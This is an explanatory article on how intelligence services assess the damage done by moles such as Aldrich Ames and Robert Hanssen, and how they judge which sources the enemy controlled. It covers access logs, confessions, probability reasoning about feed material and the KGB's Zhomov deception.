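# Intelligence damage assessments after the discovery of a double agent

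## What a damage assessment is and why one spy casts doubt on years of reports

A damage assessment is an official study of what a spy gave away and what his own side can no longer rely on as a result. Intelligence services make one after they discover that an officer or a source has been working for the enemy. They list what was lost, such as names, codes, plans and technical methods, and examine whether the information they received can be trusted. During the nine years that the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a Soviet spy, Aldrich Ames, in its ranks, its staff wrote thousands of documents in good faith. Some of them may be wrong because the enemy knew who the CIA's sources were and influenced what they reported. Nobody can pick out the bad documents by reading them, because a report from a source who has changed sides looks just like the ones he sent before.

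### Moles, and the double agents they create

Intelligence officers use the term "double agent" more narrowly than newspapers, which tend to apply it to any spy who betrays his employer. To intelligence officers, a double agent is a source who seems to spy for one service but really works for the service he pretends to spy on. An example is a Soviet colonel who meets a CIA officer once a month and hands over papers chosen by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. A mole is an officer of a service who secretly works for an enemy service, such as someone at CIA headquarters who first gave the KGB the colonel's name.

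Much of what anyone knows about the problem comes from the cases of three moles. Kim Philby joined Britain's Secret Intelligence Service in 1940, some six years after Soviet intelligence had recruited him. He ran its anti-Soviet section from 1944 and was its liaison officer in Washington from 1949 to 1951, where he could influence what Britain and the United States believed as well as steal their secrets. He came under suspicion in 1951 and fled to Moscow in 1963.

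Ames became chief of the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations in September 1983. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) that the job let him gain access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. He spied from April 1985 until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) arrested him in February 1994, and he admitted betraying "virtually all Soviet agents of the CIA" that he knew of.

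Robert Hanssen became an FBI agent in 1976 and spent most of his career on Soviet counterintelligence in New York and Washington. He spied from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991, and from 1999 until his arrest in 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) that he disclosed dozens of human sources and thousands of pages of documents, some on American strategy in a nuclear war.

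All three worked in counterintelligence, the branch that hunts enemy spies and also handles source validation, which means testing whether a service's own sources are genuine. Ames regularly took part in these reviews. A mole in such a post can therefore name a source to the enemy and then work among the people who should notice that the source is no longer genuine.

Once the enemy knows a source's name, it can arrest him. The Soviet Union executed many of the sources Ames betrayed and at least three of those Hanssen betrayed. But arrests can reveal that someone is betraying sources. When the CIA and the FBI lost one Soviet source after another in 1985 and 1986, the losses suggested that a mole was at work. A less noticeable option is to leave the source in place and choose or write his reports. He is then a controlled source, whether he consents or acts under threat. He may not even know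 he is being used, if his superiors change the information that reaches him.

Much of what a controlled source delivers will be true, because the enemy service needs him to be believed. Intelligence officers call this information feed material. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, John Deutch (1995), then the head of the CIA, named three of the main harms of the Ames case: the loss of sources at a crucial time in Soviet history; the exposure of American methods, which made spying harder in other countries too; and the opportunity for Moscow to send selected "feed" material through sources it controlled. Deutch traced that opportunity to the methods Ames gave away as well as the names. A service that knows how its opponent recruits and tests people can turn existing sources and also send new ones tailored to those methods.

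### From a source to a decision

One mole can cast doubt on reports from other sources, as an invented example shows. Suppose an engineer at a Soviet design bureau has been passing genuine papers to the CIA since 1982. In 1985 a mole identifies him to the KGB. In 1987 the engineer reports that a new fighter radar, which American equipment cannot jam, will enter service in two years.

At this point the doubt is about the man himself, and his papers will not show whether the KGB turned him in 1985. If it did, the radar story is whatever the KGB wanted Washington to hear, but if the KGB had some reason to leave him alone, the story is as reliable as his earlier ones.

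The engineer's material goes to a reports officer, who turns it into a raw report, one sent out before analysts have weighed it against other evidence. To protect the engineer, the reports officer leaves out his name and describes him in a line such as "a source with direct access whose past reporting has proved reliable". In 1984 that line was accurate. By 1987 the engineer may be a captive reporting under his captors' control, while readers still trust him because of what he sent when he was free. A reader at the Pentagon cannot check the description, or tell whether another report on the same radar, with a slightly different source description, comes from an independent source or from a second one controlled by the same captors.

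Analysts then write finished intelligence, a judgement that draws on many raw reports and is meant for decision-makers. In this case they judge that the Soviet Union will probably deploy the radar by 1989, based on reports from the engineer and a second agent, some intercepted signals, and satellite photographs of a test aircraft. The doubt now is about how much that judgement depends on the engineer's report. If the photographs and intercepts are enough to support it, removing his report would change nothing. But the analysts may have taken an ambiguous bulge on the aircraft's nose for a new radar because the engineer had told them to expect one, in which case removing his report would not correct their reading of the photographs.

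Suppose the analysts began at even odds that the radar was real, and that an honest agent is four times as likely to send such a report if it is real as if it is not. One agent's report moves the odds to 4 to 1, and a second, independent report moves them to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If the KGB controls both agents and would have sent the same story whether or not the radar was real, the two reports are no evidence either way, and the odds return to even but no lower. An assessor who assumed the opposite of whatever a controlled source had reported would make serious mistakes, because much feed material is true.

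Finally, the Air Force orders a new jammer, partly because of the estimate and partly, no doubt, for reasons of its own. An assessor can only ask, years later, whether officials would have chosen differently without the engineer's information, and those officials may have retired or have a decision to defend. A service can withdraw a raw report and analysts can revise an estimate, but the Air Force can't recover the money it spent on the jammer.

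An assessor therefore has three things to find out:

- what the spy gave away;
- which sources came under enemy control, and from what date;
- which conclusions rest on their reports.

The order matters because each answer narrows the search for the next. A source whom the mole never heard of is probably safe, at least from that mole, and a judgement that didn't draw on any suspect source needs no review. An early mistake also carries through to the later steps. If an assessor wrongly decides that the mole never saw the engineer's file, nobody reviews the engineer, his reports, the estimate or the jammer.

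### Prosecutors and inquiries

An arrest also sets off other proceedings, which are easy to confuse with a damage assessment because they rely on many of the same witnesses and files. A prosecutor has to prove particular crimes beyond reasonable doubt and needs only a few well-documented betrayals, while an assessor also has to consider betrayals that nobody can prove. If there were a one-in-three chance that the mole had read the engineer's file, a prosecutor would leave the engineer out of the indictment, but an assessor would want a warning on everything the engineer had sent since then.

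American law brings in criminal investigators early. Under a statute of October 1994, now titled *Coordination of counterintelligence activities* in the U.S. Code, an agency must tell the FBI at once of any sign that classified information may have reached a foreign power. Later amendments bar the agency from questioning an employee under full espionage investigation, or doing anything else likely to alert him, without first coordinating with the FBI. The head of the agency may decide to leave the suspect in his job so that investigators can watch him. The need to avoid alerting him makes it harder to protect the readers of doubtful reports, because a mole in counterintelligence would be likely to notice a sudden warning about an old source.

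The criminal case can also help. Ames pleaded guilty on 28 April 1994 and Hanssen in July 2001, and both agreed as part of their pleas to cooperate with the government. This let the assessors debrief them, which means questioning them systematically and at length. A contested trial might have delayed or prevented that.

Investigators also examine why nobody caught the spy sooner. The Senate committee was asking that about Ames within days of his arrest, but it limited its inquiry until the guilty pleas removed the risk of spoiling a trial. At its request, the CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, interviewed over 300 people and produced a report of more than 450 pages. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed more than 368,000 pages of material for a similar inquiry into Hanssen, and concluded that the FBI had long been chasing the wrong suspect at the wrong agency. Such inquiries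 deal with supervisors, polygraph tests and unexplained money. Judging whether a report on a radar was sound requires different people.

In the Ames case those people were the Damage Assessment Team, a group of analysts and operations officers under Richard Haver that worked for about a year and a half. The division of labour was not strict, and the team's finding that most troubled Deutch was a failure inside the CIA. Its officers knew or suspected that the KGB controlled the sources of some of the most sensitive reports, but they had not told readers.

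### Who must make a damage assessment in the United States

The American rules are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Damage Assessments*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 732. The Federation of American Scientists, in *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*, dates it to 27 June 2014. The directive requires an assessment whenever an actual or suspected disclosure or compromise of classified national intelligence may damage national security. An assessment is optional when someone has only lost such intelligence, misused it, or seen or altered it without authority.

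Which agencies conduct a damage assessment depends on whose intelligence was compromised. If it came from a single agency and affects no other, the head of that agency conducts the assessment after confirming this with the National Counterintelligence Executive. In every other case, the affected agencies must take part in a joint assessment, which the Executive may lead. Ames betrayed sources of both the CIA and the FBI, so a case like his would require a joint assessment. The Executive's office has since been renamed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, as amended to December 2024, assigns it to oversee and coordinate damage assessments. That task dates from the Counterintelligence Enhancement Act of 2002, one of the laws on which the directive is based.

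Every assessment must cover ten points. The assessors have to identify what the spy or leaker compromised and how, gauge the impact, and estimate the damage to national security, including damage to sources and methods. They must look for foreign involvement and for weaknesses in security or personnel management that made the compromise possible, which partly addresses why nobody caught the spy. They must also judge how far the material might spread and where more damage will follow if nobody acts. Finally, they must provide recommendations and a summary for use in future cases. Agencies may carry out a quicker "equity review" to establish what was compromised and whose it was, but it contains no analysis or recommendations and does not count as a damage assessment.

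The list covers the assessor's three questions unevenly. It is thorough about what was lost, but it does not expressly require anyone to work out which sources the enemy had turned, or to search finished intelligence for conclusions that depend on them. An assessor could do both as part of estimating the damage to sources or searching for further damage, and a conscientious one presumably would. The drafters seem to have had leaks in mind at least as much as moles, and a leak to a newspaper does not usually corrupt incoming reports.

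Under the directive, affected parties also check the draft assessment for factual accuracy, and agency heads must carry out the measures that the final version recommends. An agency must consult the Director of National Intelligence before telling a foreign government that its information is involved, and the United States will not normally tell that government which security weaknesses allowed the compromise.

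In December 2023 Congress backed the directive with a law. The U.S. Code now requires the Director to notify the congressional intelligence committees within seven days of learning of an actual or potential significant disclosure or compromise. If the disclosure or compromise has actually occurred, the Director or the head of the agency where it originated must also begin a damage assessment within the same seven days, following Directive 732 or its replacement. The Director must brief the committees within 30 days of the start of the assessment and every 90 days after that, and must give them copies of the disclosed documents and the final assessment. These duties apply only to significant disclosures or compromises, but the section does not define "significant" or set a deadline for finishing the assessment.

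## Working out what the spy knew and when the spying began

An assessor first lists everything the spy could have seen, then narrows the list to what he probably took and tries to date each loss. R. James Woolsey, Deutch's predecessor as head of the CIA, gave Haver that job on 10 March 1994, seventeen days after the FBI arrested Ames. *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey re Damage Assessment* (Woolsey, 1994) split the work into two phases because a prosecution was pending. In the first, Haver was to inventory the classified information to which Ames "may have had access" and support the prosecutors while the case lasted. The second would build on the inventory to produce a full assessment, covering the effects on human intelligence and, "if the evidence warrants", the harm to people who had relied on reports from the sources concerned.

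An inventory was practical while Ames awaited trial because staff could compile much of it from office records without questioning him. Some of his possible victims needed a warning sooner. The CIA and the FBI had already briefed the military services' counterintelligence chiefs on 4 March, and a memorandum released by the CIA, *Ames Case* (1994), records the view that Ames had probably betrayed Defense Department operations too.

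### Everything within reach

The spy's postings are the natural place to start. After his counterintelligence job, Ames ran a branch in the CIA's Rome office from 1986 to 1989. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that he had access there to agents' true names, the plans for meeting them and the reports they produced. He also learned secrets outside his regular duties. In August and September 1985 he took part in 20 sessions with Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had just defected, and told the KGB everything Yurchenko was revealing. Colleagues in Rome later remembered Ames asking about cases unrelated to his work, but none of them had recorded it at the time.

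Hanssen's access is harder to reconstruct. In New York, while still on a criminal squad, he spent hours in the FBI's closed file room reading Soviet espionage cases, and from them he identified some of the Bureau's most important Soviet sources. Nobody restricted or monitored the room, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. In 1981 he moved to the headquarters Budget Unit, where he received sensitive material from every part of the Intelligence Division because the unit had to justify the FBI's spending to Congress.

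After Hanssen's arrest, the Attorney General asked William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA, to examine the FBI's security. Webster chaired the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, whose report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), describes how Hanssen learned secrets over lunch, walked uninvited into classified meetings and went back to see former colleagues after changing jobs. In 1993 he returned to his old section and generated a description of its double-agent cases. The report also quotes a CIA finding that Ames was surprised to find double-agent cases on a computer when he signed on.

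An assessor can also start with a lost source and list everyone who had access to his file. The FBI tried this after it learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested its two best KGB sources, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. A six-person task force found that document controls were too poor to establish who in the FBI had known about the two men. Because the records were so poor, the absence of Hanssen's name from a file is not evidence that he never read it.

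An inventory of what a spy had access to therefore has to be broad, and it settles very little by itself. An assessor who considered only Ames's access would have to doubt everything that the CIA's operations involving Soviet intelligence officers produced over nine years.

### What the computer logs could show

For Hanssen's last years, the FBI had better evidence than a list of his postings. Its Automated Case Support system, a database of investigative files introduced in October 1995, recorded each user's searches. After the arrest, FBI staff went through Hanssen's logs and identified thousands of files that he had downloaded or had kept on the screen long enough to read or print. The commission said it "remains unclear" how many he passed on.

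The main weakness of an access log is that it records only that someone looked at a file, though it gives the file and the date more precisely than any witness can. Hanssen ran more than 20 searches on the names of Bill Clinton's family, and nosiness seems a likelier motive than a Russian request. Other searches look far more sinister. The FBI agent Stefan Pluta listed dozens of them in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*. Hanssen searched for his own name in July 1997 and for "dead drop" together with "KGB" in March 1998. A dead drop is a hiding place where a spy and his handlers leave packages for each other. He later searched for his street and the park where he made exchanges.

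By the official accounts, Hanssen got back in touch with Moscow about two years after the earliest of those searches. An assessor who had only the log might reasonably have concluded that he was already spying again in 1997. But Hanssen may just have been afraid that the FBI would find out about his old crimes, which would also explain the searches.

A log can also make the loss look smaller than it was. Staff who uploaded a restricted document often described it in an unrestricted field, and Hanssen found these summaries "very revealing". A document in a restricted case file might also be stored, unprotected, in an administrative file. An assessor who checked only the restricted file would then find no trace of Hanssen and might wrongly conclude that the source was safe.

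An inventory has to cover copies as well as originals. Intelligence agents in the FBI's New York office distrusted the system and generally refused to load certain national-security material into it. Hanssen still put two of their human sources in jeopardy, because New York had sent paper copies to other field offices, which loaded them into the system.

No such logs existed for 1985 to 1991, when Hanssen was most active. The best evidence for that period came from Moscow.

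### The KGB's own records

Pluta's affidavit, filed in February 2001, drew on operational files from the KGB and its Russian successor, information from former officers of those services, and a recording of a 1986 telephone call. The FBI also had a plastic bag, with two of Hanssen's fingerprints on it, that the spy had used to wrap a delivery. Pluta did not explain how the FBI obtained the files. The Los Angeles Times, in *FBI Spy Contrite, Gets Life Sentence*, reported that information from a Russian defector alerted American officials to Hanssen.

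The great advantage of an enemy service's file is that it records what the service received. Pluta could describe 22 packages that Hanssen had left for his handlers, 26 computer diskettes and more than 6,000 pages of documents, and could date many of the deliveries to the day. No American record of the deliveries was nearly as detailed.

The KGB did not know its spy's name, however, and called him "B", so the FBI had to identify him by matching the file against Hanssen's life. "B" wrote in May 1990 that a promotion would mean more travel, just as the FBI was moving Hanssen to its inspection staff, and he had twice gone silent for long periods while Hanssen was working in New York. Assessors can also use what they know of Hanssen's work to interpret the file. One entry identifies a stolen document only by a title that translates roughly as "National Intelligence Program for 87", and knowing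 what Hanssen was handling in September 1987 helps them work out which American document it was.

Enemy files also have gaps. Hanssen's handlers sometimes could not get past the encryption on his disks, so the file may list deliveries that nobody in Moscow read, at least at first. Which papers come out also depends on the choices and luck of the person who brings them. The most serious gap in this case was that the KGB's file began in October 1985. Hanssen had first spied for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and had kept that from the KGB. Relying on the evidence it had, the FBI alleged in its affidavit that his spying began in 1985, six years after it actually did.

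A defector's memory has similar limits, because an officer knows only the cases he encountered. Yurchenko told the CIA in 1985 that he had seen cables about a former CIA employee called "Robert". The accurate tip led to Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983. Yurchenko placed the cables in 1984, but according to the Senate committee Howard met the KGB in January 1985, so either they had been in contact earlier or Yurchenko had the date slightly wrong. There is no evidence that he knew about Ames, who was present at the debriefing. The tip also did some harm, because for a while Howard seemed to explain losses that Ames had caused.

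### Putting a date on each loss

At least two dates matter for each secret, the day the spy learned it and the day he handed it over, and they can be years apart. Hanssen had no contact with Soviet intelligence from 1981 until October 1985, but he spent the last two of those years in the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit, and much of what he gave the KGB after resuming contact came from there. He spent more than a year collecting the documents for his last successful delivery, in November 2000.

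A pause in spying therefore postpones a loss without preventing it, but the delay still matters to an assessor. If Hanssen first read about a source in 1983, that source was safe from him until October 1985, so Hanssen's spying gives no reason to doubt the source's reports from the two years between. This holds only if the pause was real. Hanssen said he broke with the GRU after his wife caught him in the basement with one of its messages in the spring of 1981, and that he confessed to a priest and gave money to charity. An assessor would want some support for that account before clearing two years of reports.

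When Hanssen entered his plea, the Los Angeles Times article *Hanssen Pleads Guilty to Spying* reported that he had begun spying earlier than previously thought. The inspector general later placed his first approach in November 1979. During that early period, Hanssen identified Dmitri Polyakov, code-named "Top Hat", to the GRU. The Webster commission called Polyakov the highest-ranking military intelligence officer ever to spy for the West. Ames also betrayed Polyakov, but he did not begin spying until April 1985. Anyone who had dated Polyakov's exposure from Ames's betrayal therefore had to re-examine roughly five and a half more years.

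Even the later dates are uncertain. The Webster commission and the inspector general both questioned Hanssen, but the commission put his return to spying in October 1999, while the inspector general concluded that he had resumed contact with the Russians in July and been paid in August.

When the evidence gives only a range of dates for the start of the spying, an assessor does best to use the earliest plausible date for putting warnings on reports and to keep a separate best estimate for everything else. Using too early a date means analysts waste some time rechecking genuine reports, but using too late a date leaves reports written by the enemy in use without a warning.

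### What a confession is worth

The spy is the only witness to every theft, and the American government made major concessions to get Hanssen's account. The Justice Department's *Hanssen Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2001) gives the terms. He received life without parole instead of a possible death sentence and had to submit to full debriefings by the intelligence agencies. His wife would receive a survivor's annuity from his pension if she kept cooperating. Before agreeing to these terms, officials had questioned him under oath over two weeks. According to CBS News, Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson said waiving the death penalty was the only way to get Hanssen's cooperation and assess the damage.

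Ames had made a similar bargain in 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the statement of facts that he and the government agreed for the court fell "far short" of a complete account, so the debriefings had to supply the rest. The CIA's *Information/Requirements/Tasking from Ames Debriefing Reports* (1994) shows that by 13 May, about two weeks after the plea, the agency was preparing extracts from the debriefings for other officials to act on.

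Some losses are almost impossible to learn about except from the spy. In Rome, Ames met a KGB officer from Moscow three times inside a Soviet compound, typically for three or four hours. No other American knew about these meetings, and what he disclosed in conversation left no missing documents to trace. But even a truthful spy is a poor witness. Ames said that he often drank heavily before and during such meetings. Neither he nor Hanssen could have listed everything he gave away, because Ames carried papers out of the office by the shopping bag and Hanssen, before one delivery, "grabbed the first thing" he could lay his hands on.

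A spy also has reasons to hold back. He is practiced at lying, he may want to protect his family or play down his guilt, and he knows which secrets his questioners cannot check. RFE/RL reported that if Hanssen's questioners thought he was withholding information, the government could cancel his agreement and put him on trial, with the death penalty possible again. That gave him a strong reason to admit whatever investigators could prove, but a weaker one to volunteer something that only he and a few people in Moscow knew.

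Investigators therefore compare the confession with the evidence they already have, and the comparison is less reliable the more the spy knows about that evidence. Suppose they hold an enemy file that lists 40 stolen documents, and the spy, who has never seen it, names 60, of which 30 are in the file. He has named three-quarters of the documents they can check. If he is equally forthcoming about the others, his 60 are three-quarters of the total, which is then about 80. The file and the confession together account for 70, so about ten are still missing. If the spy has seen the file, however, he can appear candid by naming all 40 documents in it and 20 more. The same calculation then gives a total of 60, with none missing, however many others he has concealed.

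Hanssen was closer to the second position, because he had learned much of the FBI's evidence from the affidavit. His agreement with it therefore proves little. But the affidavit also showed him that the FBI thought he had started in 1985, and he still admitted to starting in 1979 and to betraying Polyakov, which American investigators had not known about. An admission that harms the speaker and that nobody was in a position to extract is the best evidence a confession can offer. He could still have given up one secret to make his silence about others more believable.

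Investigators interviewed Robert Hanssen for more than 200 hours over some 75 days, but they disagreed about how far to believe him, according to a court filing described in *U.S. Authorities Question FBI Spy's Candor* (Los Angeles Times, 2002). The FBI found him in "substantial compliance" with his plea agreement because his answers matched independent evidence and sometimes added new facts that were damaging to him. The Webster commission was also fairly satisfied, but the CIA-led damage assessment team and the inspector general had "serious reservations". The team suspected that he was using a poor memory to hide things, and a polygraph test had given questionable results.

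These judgements can be reconciled because the FBI and the damage assessors were asking different questions. The FBI was asking whether Hanssen had kept to his plea agreement, and prosecutors believed that they would need evidence of "a complete failure to cooperate" to get out of it. The damage assessors needed to know what he had left out. Hanssen could have cooperated enough to keep the agreement while still leaving things out, so the court's acceptance of the plea does not guarantee that his account was complete.

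The inspector general's staff checked Hanssen's story against events. He said that he stopped spying in December 1991 out of guilt. They were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and the CIA had begun a new search for a mole. He denied that money was the reason for his failed approach to a GRU officer in July 1993, but he had asked his mother for $10,000 the same day. Motives matter because a spy who lies about why he stopped is less credible about when he stopped. Finances matter more directly, because a payment that doesn't match any known delivery may be evidence of an undiscovered one.

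Ames's account was more reliable on some points than on others. The FBI identified more than 14 meetings with his Soviet go-between in Washington from May 1985 to July 1986, and Ames thought there had been a few more, so on that point he admitted more than the FBI could prove. His admission that the KGB had paid him over $1.8 million by May 1989 agrees with a KGB accounting, but this is weak evidence of candour because the FBI retrieved that document in its investigation. He told the committee's chairman that his first approach to the KGB was a "one time deal", but told FBI debriefers that, looking back, he had left it open-ended so that the KGB would expect more. He also claimed never to have told his cover story, that his wife's family was rich, in front of her, but at least one colleague remembered her being there. She had also pleaded guilty, which gave him a reason to play down what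 she knew.

The two public inquiries into Hanssen were separate from the damage assessment. The inspector general's team, which was judging the FBI's performance, conducted more than 200 interviews in 12 states and the District of Columbia. It wrote a 674-page Top Secret report, and a 31-page summary is public. Webster's staff conducted about 400 interviews, spoke to Hanssen four times, and stated that nobody had asked them to assess the damage. They did report that an FBI employee involved in the preliminary damage assessment counted over 50 human sources and potential recruits whom Hanssen had betrayed.

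The CIA-led team doubted Hanssen, but its damage assessment remains classified, so outsiders don't know how much of what he said it managed to check. When the judge sentenced him in May 2002, the team was still looking for corroboration. Elaine Shannon, a *Time* correspondent who had co-written a book about him, told PBS NewsHour that day that officials had only a partial list of what he had given Moscow. She said they wanted him alive so they could go back and ask him about the rest.

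## Deciding which sources had come under enemy control

Once assessors know whom a spy betrayed, they have to find out what the enemy did with each person. A source whom the KGB arrested and shot is a fairly simple case, because his reports stopped. Smithsonian Magazine (2015) counted ten such executions after the losses of 1985. The difficult sources in the Ames case were those who kept reporting for years after he could have named them.

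The CIA should have had very few sources left in Moscow by 1987. Its Inspector General concluded in 1994 that the agency had lost "essentially its entire cadre of Soviet sources" in 1985 and 1986. Anyone still reporting from Moscow in 1987 had therefore escaped those losses, had volunteered after them, or was reporting because the KGB allowed him to.

### How the Damage Assessment Team sorted the sources

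Richard Haver's team reviewed the credibility of all the CIA's Soviet sources from the mid-1980s onward and divided them into three groups:

- betrayed sources, whom Ames admitted naming and who nevertheless went on reporting;
- doubtful sources, whom Ames may have named or whom his spying may have helped the KGB to identify;
- apparently untouched sources, whom neither Ames nor Moscow seemed to have uncovered.

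The team regarded the betrayed sources' reports as suspect, but accepted that some might be genuine information that the KGB had passed as feed material. The main date for judging those reports is 13 June 1985, when, according to *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), Ames gave the KGB the identities of more than a dozen Soviet agents.

A betrayed source might not know that anything had changed. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the KGB helped to hide Ames's role by using "long-leash" tactics. It found plausible pretexts to reduce a suspected agent's access to secrets, kept him under surveillance and delayed arresting him. He would still report honestly what he saw, so an analyst looking for falsehoods would find none, but his reports would leave out anything the KGB had moved beyond his reach.

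The team considered the sources that seemed untouched credible, though some people worried that Moscow had found them too. That judgement depended on the list of known moles being complete. The Intercept (2022), drawing on a book by the former CIA officer Robert Baer, reported that after Ames's arrest the CIA secretly created another team to look for losses that the betrayals by Ames and Edward Lee Howard could not explain. It was right to look, because nobody had yet caught Hanssen, and a source betrayed by Hanssen but not by Ames would have looked untouched in 1995.

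Most of the argument was about the doubtful sources. Questioning Ames could not settle it, because he had given Moscow much more than names. In *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, Risen quoted Deutch's list, which included finished intelligence reports, State and Defense Department cables, and the CIA's techniques for communicating with agents. If one of those cables repeated a remark from a meeting of six Soviet officials, the KGB could watch all six and find the source, even if Ames had never heard his name.

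The source's continued freedom didn't settle the question either. An arrest would have shown that the KGB knew about him, but he could be expected to remain free whether the KGB had missed him or turned him.

A mistake in either direction would do harm. If the team cleared a controlled source, the KGB's version of events would stay in the files with an official endorsement. If it condemned a genuine one, analysts would throw away some of the few true reports they had about the Soviet Union's last years. The officers who had run these cases also had their reputations at stake. Paul Redmond, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence whom Orleans quotes, described a "refusal of officers to believe" that the enemy might control their cases, especially when promotions depended on them. By Risen's account, the CIA had sent out 95 reports without a proper warning, and most of them, 60, came from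 sources it only suspected. The other 35 came from sources it knew to be double agents.

### Why accurate reports prove little

Checking whether a doubtful source's reports turned out to be true helps surprisingly little in deciding whether the enemy controlled that source, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the KGB controls a certain source. Genuine sources make mistakes, so about 90 percent of their reports check out. Because so much feed material is true, 80 percent of a controlled source's reports also check out. Each correct report therefore multiplies the odds of control by 80/90, or about 0.89. Five correct reports in a row lower the odds from 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 0.24, which is a probability of 19 percent. It would take 18 correct reports in a row to bring the probability below 5 percent.

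A wrong report changes the estimate more than a correct one. A controlled source is twice as likely to send a wrong report (20 percent against 10), so receiving one doubles the odds that the source is controlled. One wrong report after the five correct ones would raise the probability of control to about 32 percent, slightly above where it began.

The test is weaker than these figures suggest, because they are based on the assumption that the KGB can't tell which reports the CIA will be able to check, and often it can make a good guess. A satellite, for example, can count the aircraft at an airfield but can't photograph what the designers intend to build next. If the KGB makes sure that 90 percent of the checkable reports are true, the controlled source does as well as the genuine one, and the assessor's suspicion will stay at 30 percent however many reports prove correct. If 95 percent are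 true, five correct reports ought to raise his suspicion to about 36 percent. In both cases, the KGB can still lie in the reports that nobody can check.

In November 1995, there was a public dispute over how much of the actual feed material was false. Larry Combest, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said there was no evidence that Soviet or Russian sources had passed "bogus" information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995), he thought the KGB had supplied genuine information to give its double agents good credentials. An editorial, the Los Angeles Times' *A Wounded Image Shadows the CIA*, called the information "usually false or deceptive". The team's report was classified, so the public could not tell who was closer to the truth. If Combest was right, men working for the KGB had sent the CIA accurate reports for years, and the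 CIA could not have determined their loyalty by checking whether their reports were accurate.

A better test is whether a report hurt the enemy. The KGB had long been reluctant to give away real secrets through double agents, partly because the officers who approved the release feared that a superior would later call it treason. Ames said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military was willing to sign off on releasing even a worthless document. If a genuine source has a 40 percent chance of delivering something truly damaging within a year, and a controlled source has only a 5 percent chance, one such delivery cuts the odds of control by a factor of eight. An assessor who had put the probability of control at 30 percent would lower it to about 5 percent. It would take roughly 18 ordinary correct reports to lower it as much.

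This test works only while the enemy is unwilling to do what is needed to pass it, or doesn't know what that is. Ames could tell the KGB what was needed. He disclosed early on several supposed sources whom the CIA had already recognised as KGB plants, and the KGB could learn from those cases what had given its men away. Orleans reports that Ames later explicitly coached his handlers on sending better plants.

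### The false volunteer who explained the losses

Long before Haver's team existed, the CIA had begun trying to explain why it was losing sources. According to the CIA Inspector General, from late 1985 the agency considered three explanations: the sources or the officers handling them had made mistakes, someone had broken into the Moscow station or its communications, or there was a mole. The KGB tried to mislead the CIA by supplying evidence for the first two, which would protect Ames.

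Between March and October 1986, an anonymous "Mister X", who said he was a KGB officer, sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn. He claimed that a technical penetration of the Moscow station had exposed a recently lost source. The CIA later concluded that Mister X did not exist. To blame the losses on CIA mistakes, the KGB needed someone who could plausibly have seen them. It chose Aleksandr Zhomov, a 32-year-old with ten years in the KGB who supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow.

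In May 1987 Zhomov slipped a package to Jack Downing, the chief of the CIA's Moscow station, on the overnight train to Leningrad. It contained recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note. In the note Zhomov described his job accurately without giving his name, said his marriage was failing and he wanted to live in America, and offered to spy. He told Downing to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas every Friday night and leave the car unlocked with his briefcase inside. Zhomov would get in, supposedly to search the briefcase for the KGB, and leave documents there.

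The plan made sense for a man in Zhomov's position, but it also meant that no CIA officer could question him in person. In Moscow, the KGB could obstruct all six of the traditional ways of validating a source that Orleans lists: comparing his reports with other sources, setting him tasks as tests, gathering information about him independently, giving him a polygraph test, watching him, and asking a source inside the enemy service.

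Zhomov then earned trust by appearing to betray a KGB operation. In June he warned that the KGB would soon send a series of false volunteers to the Moscow station to keep it too busy to deal with real ones. The false volunteers began to arrive in July and fitted his descriptions, because the KGB was sending both them and him. He had passed the test of harming the enemy, but the KGB had created the secret for him to give away.

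Also in June, he delivered a complete and accurate list of the sources the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with their fates. He attributed every loss to skilful KGB surveillance and careless CIA work. The CIA could confirm many of the names, but it had no way to check the explanation, which was the part that mattered to the KGB.

He also benefited from a belief among many CIA officers that the KGB would never use one of its own staff officers as bait. The belief came from a 1971 study of past Soviet volunteers by Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, who found no case of the KGB doing this, apparently because a staff officer who really defected could reveal too much. Ames had worked among Gerber's colleagues for years, and Orleans thinks he probably told the KGB about their belief.

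Gerber was by then head of the CIA's Soviet division, and he was suspicious of Zhomov from the start. He and Redmond, then his deputy, decided to run the case anyway. They reasoned that Zhomov would be valuable if he was genuine, and that if he was false, his reports would show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. This was sensible, because a KGB officer sent to blame the losses on surveillance would have been good evidence that surveillance did not fully explain them. But the CIA could draw that inference only after deciding that Zhomov was false, which took three years.

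Meanwhile, the Moscow station had to keep meeting the false volunteers, because turning them away might have exposed Zhomov, and they took up most of its time. In 1989, Zhomov's information apparently led the CIA to discard reports from a genuine volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko, as possibly the KGB's work. Ames was one of the few officers who objected.

Counterintelligence officers wanted to test Zhomov with questions, but some of their superiors worried that sharp questioning would "make him mad". His answers were "vague or improbable". He said he was saving his best information until the CIA had got him out of the country, yet he never asked when that would be. In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former colleague, defected in New Jersey. He recognised Zhomov's photograph and said that Zhomov was happily married.

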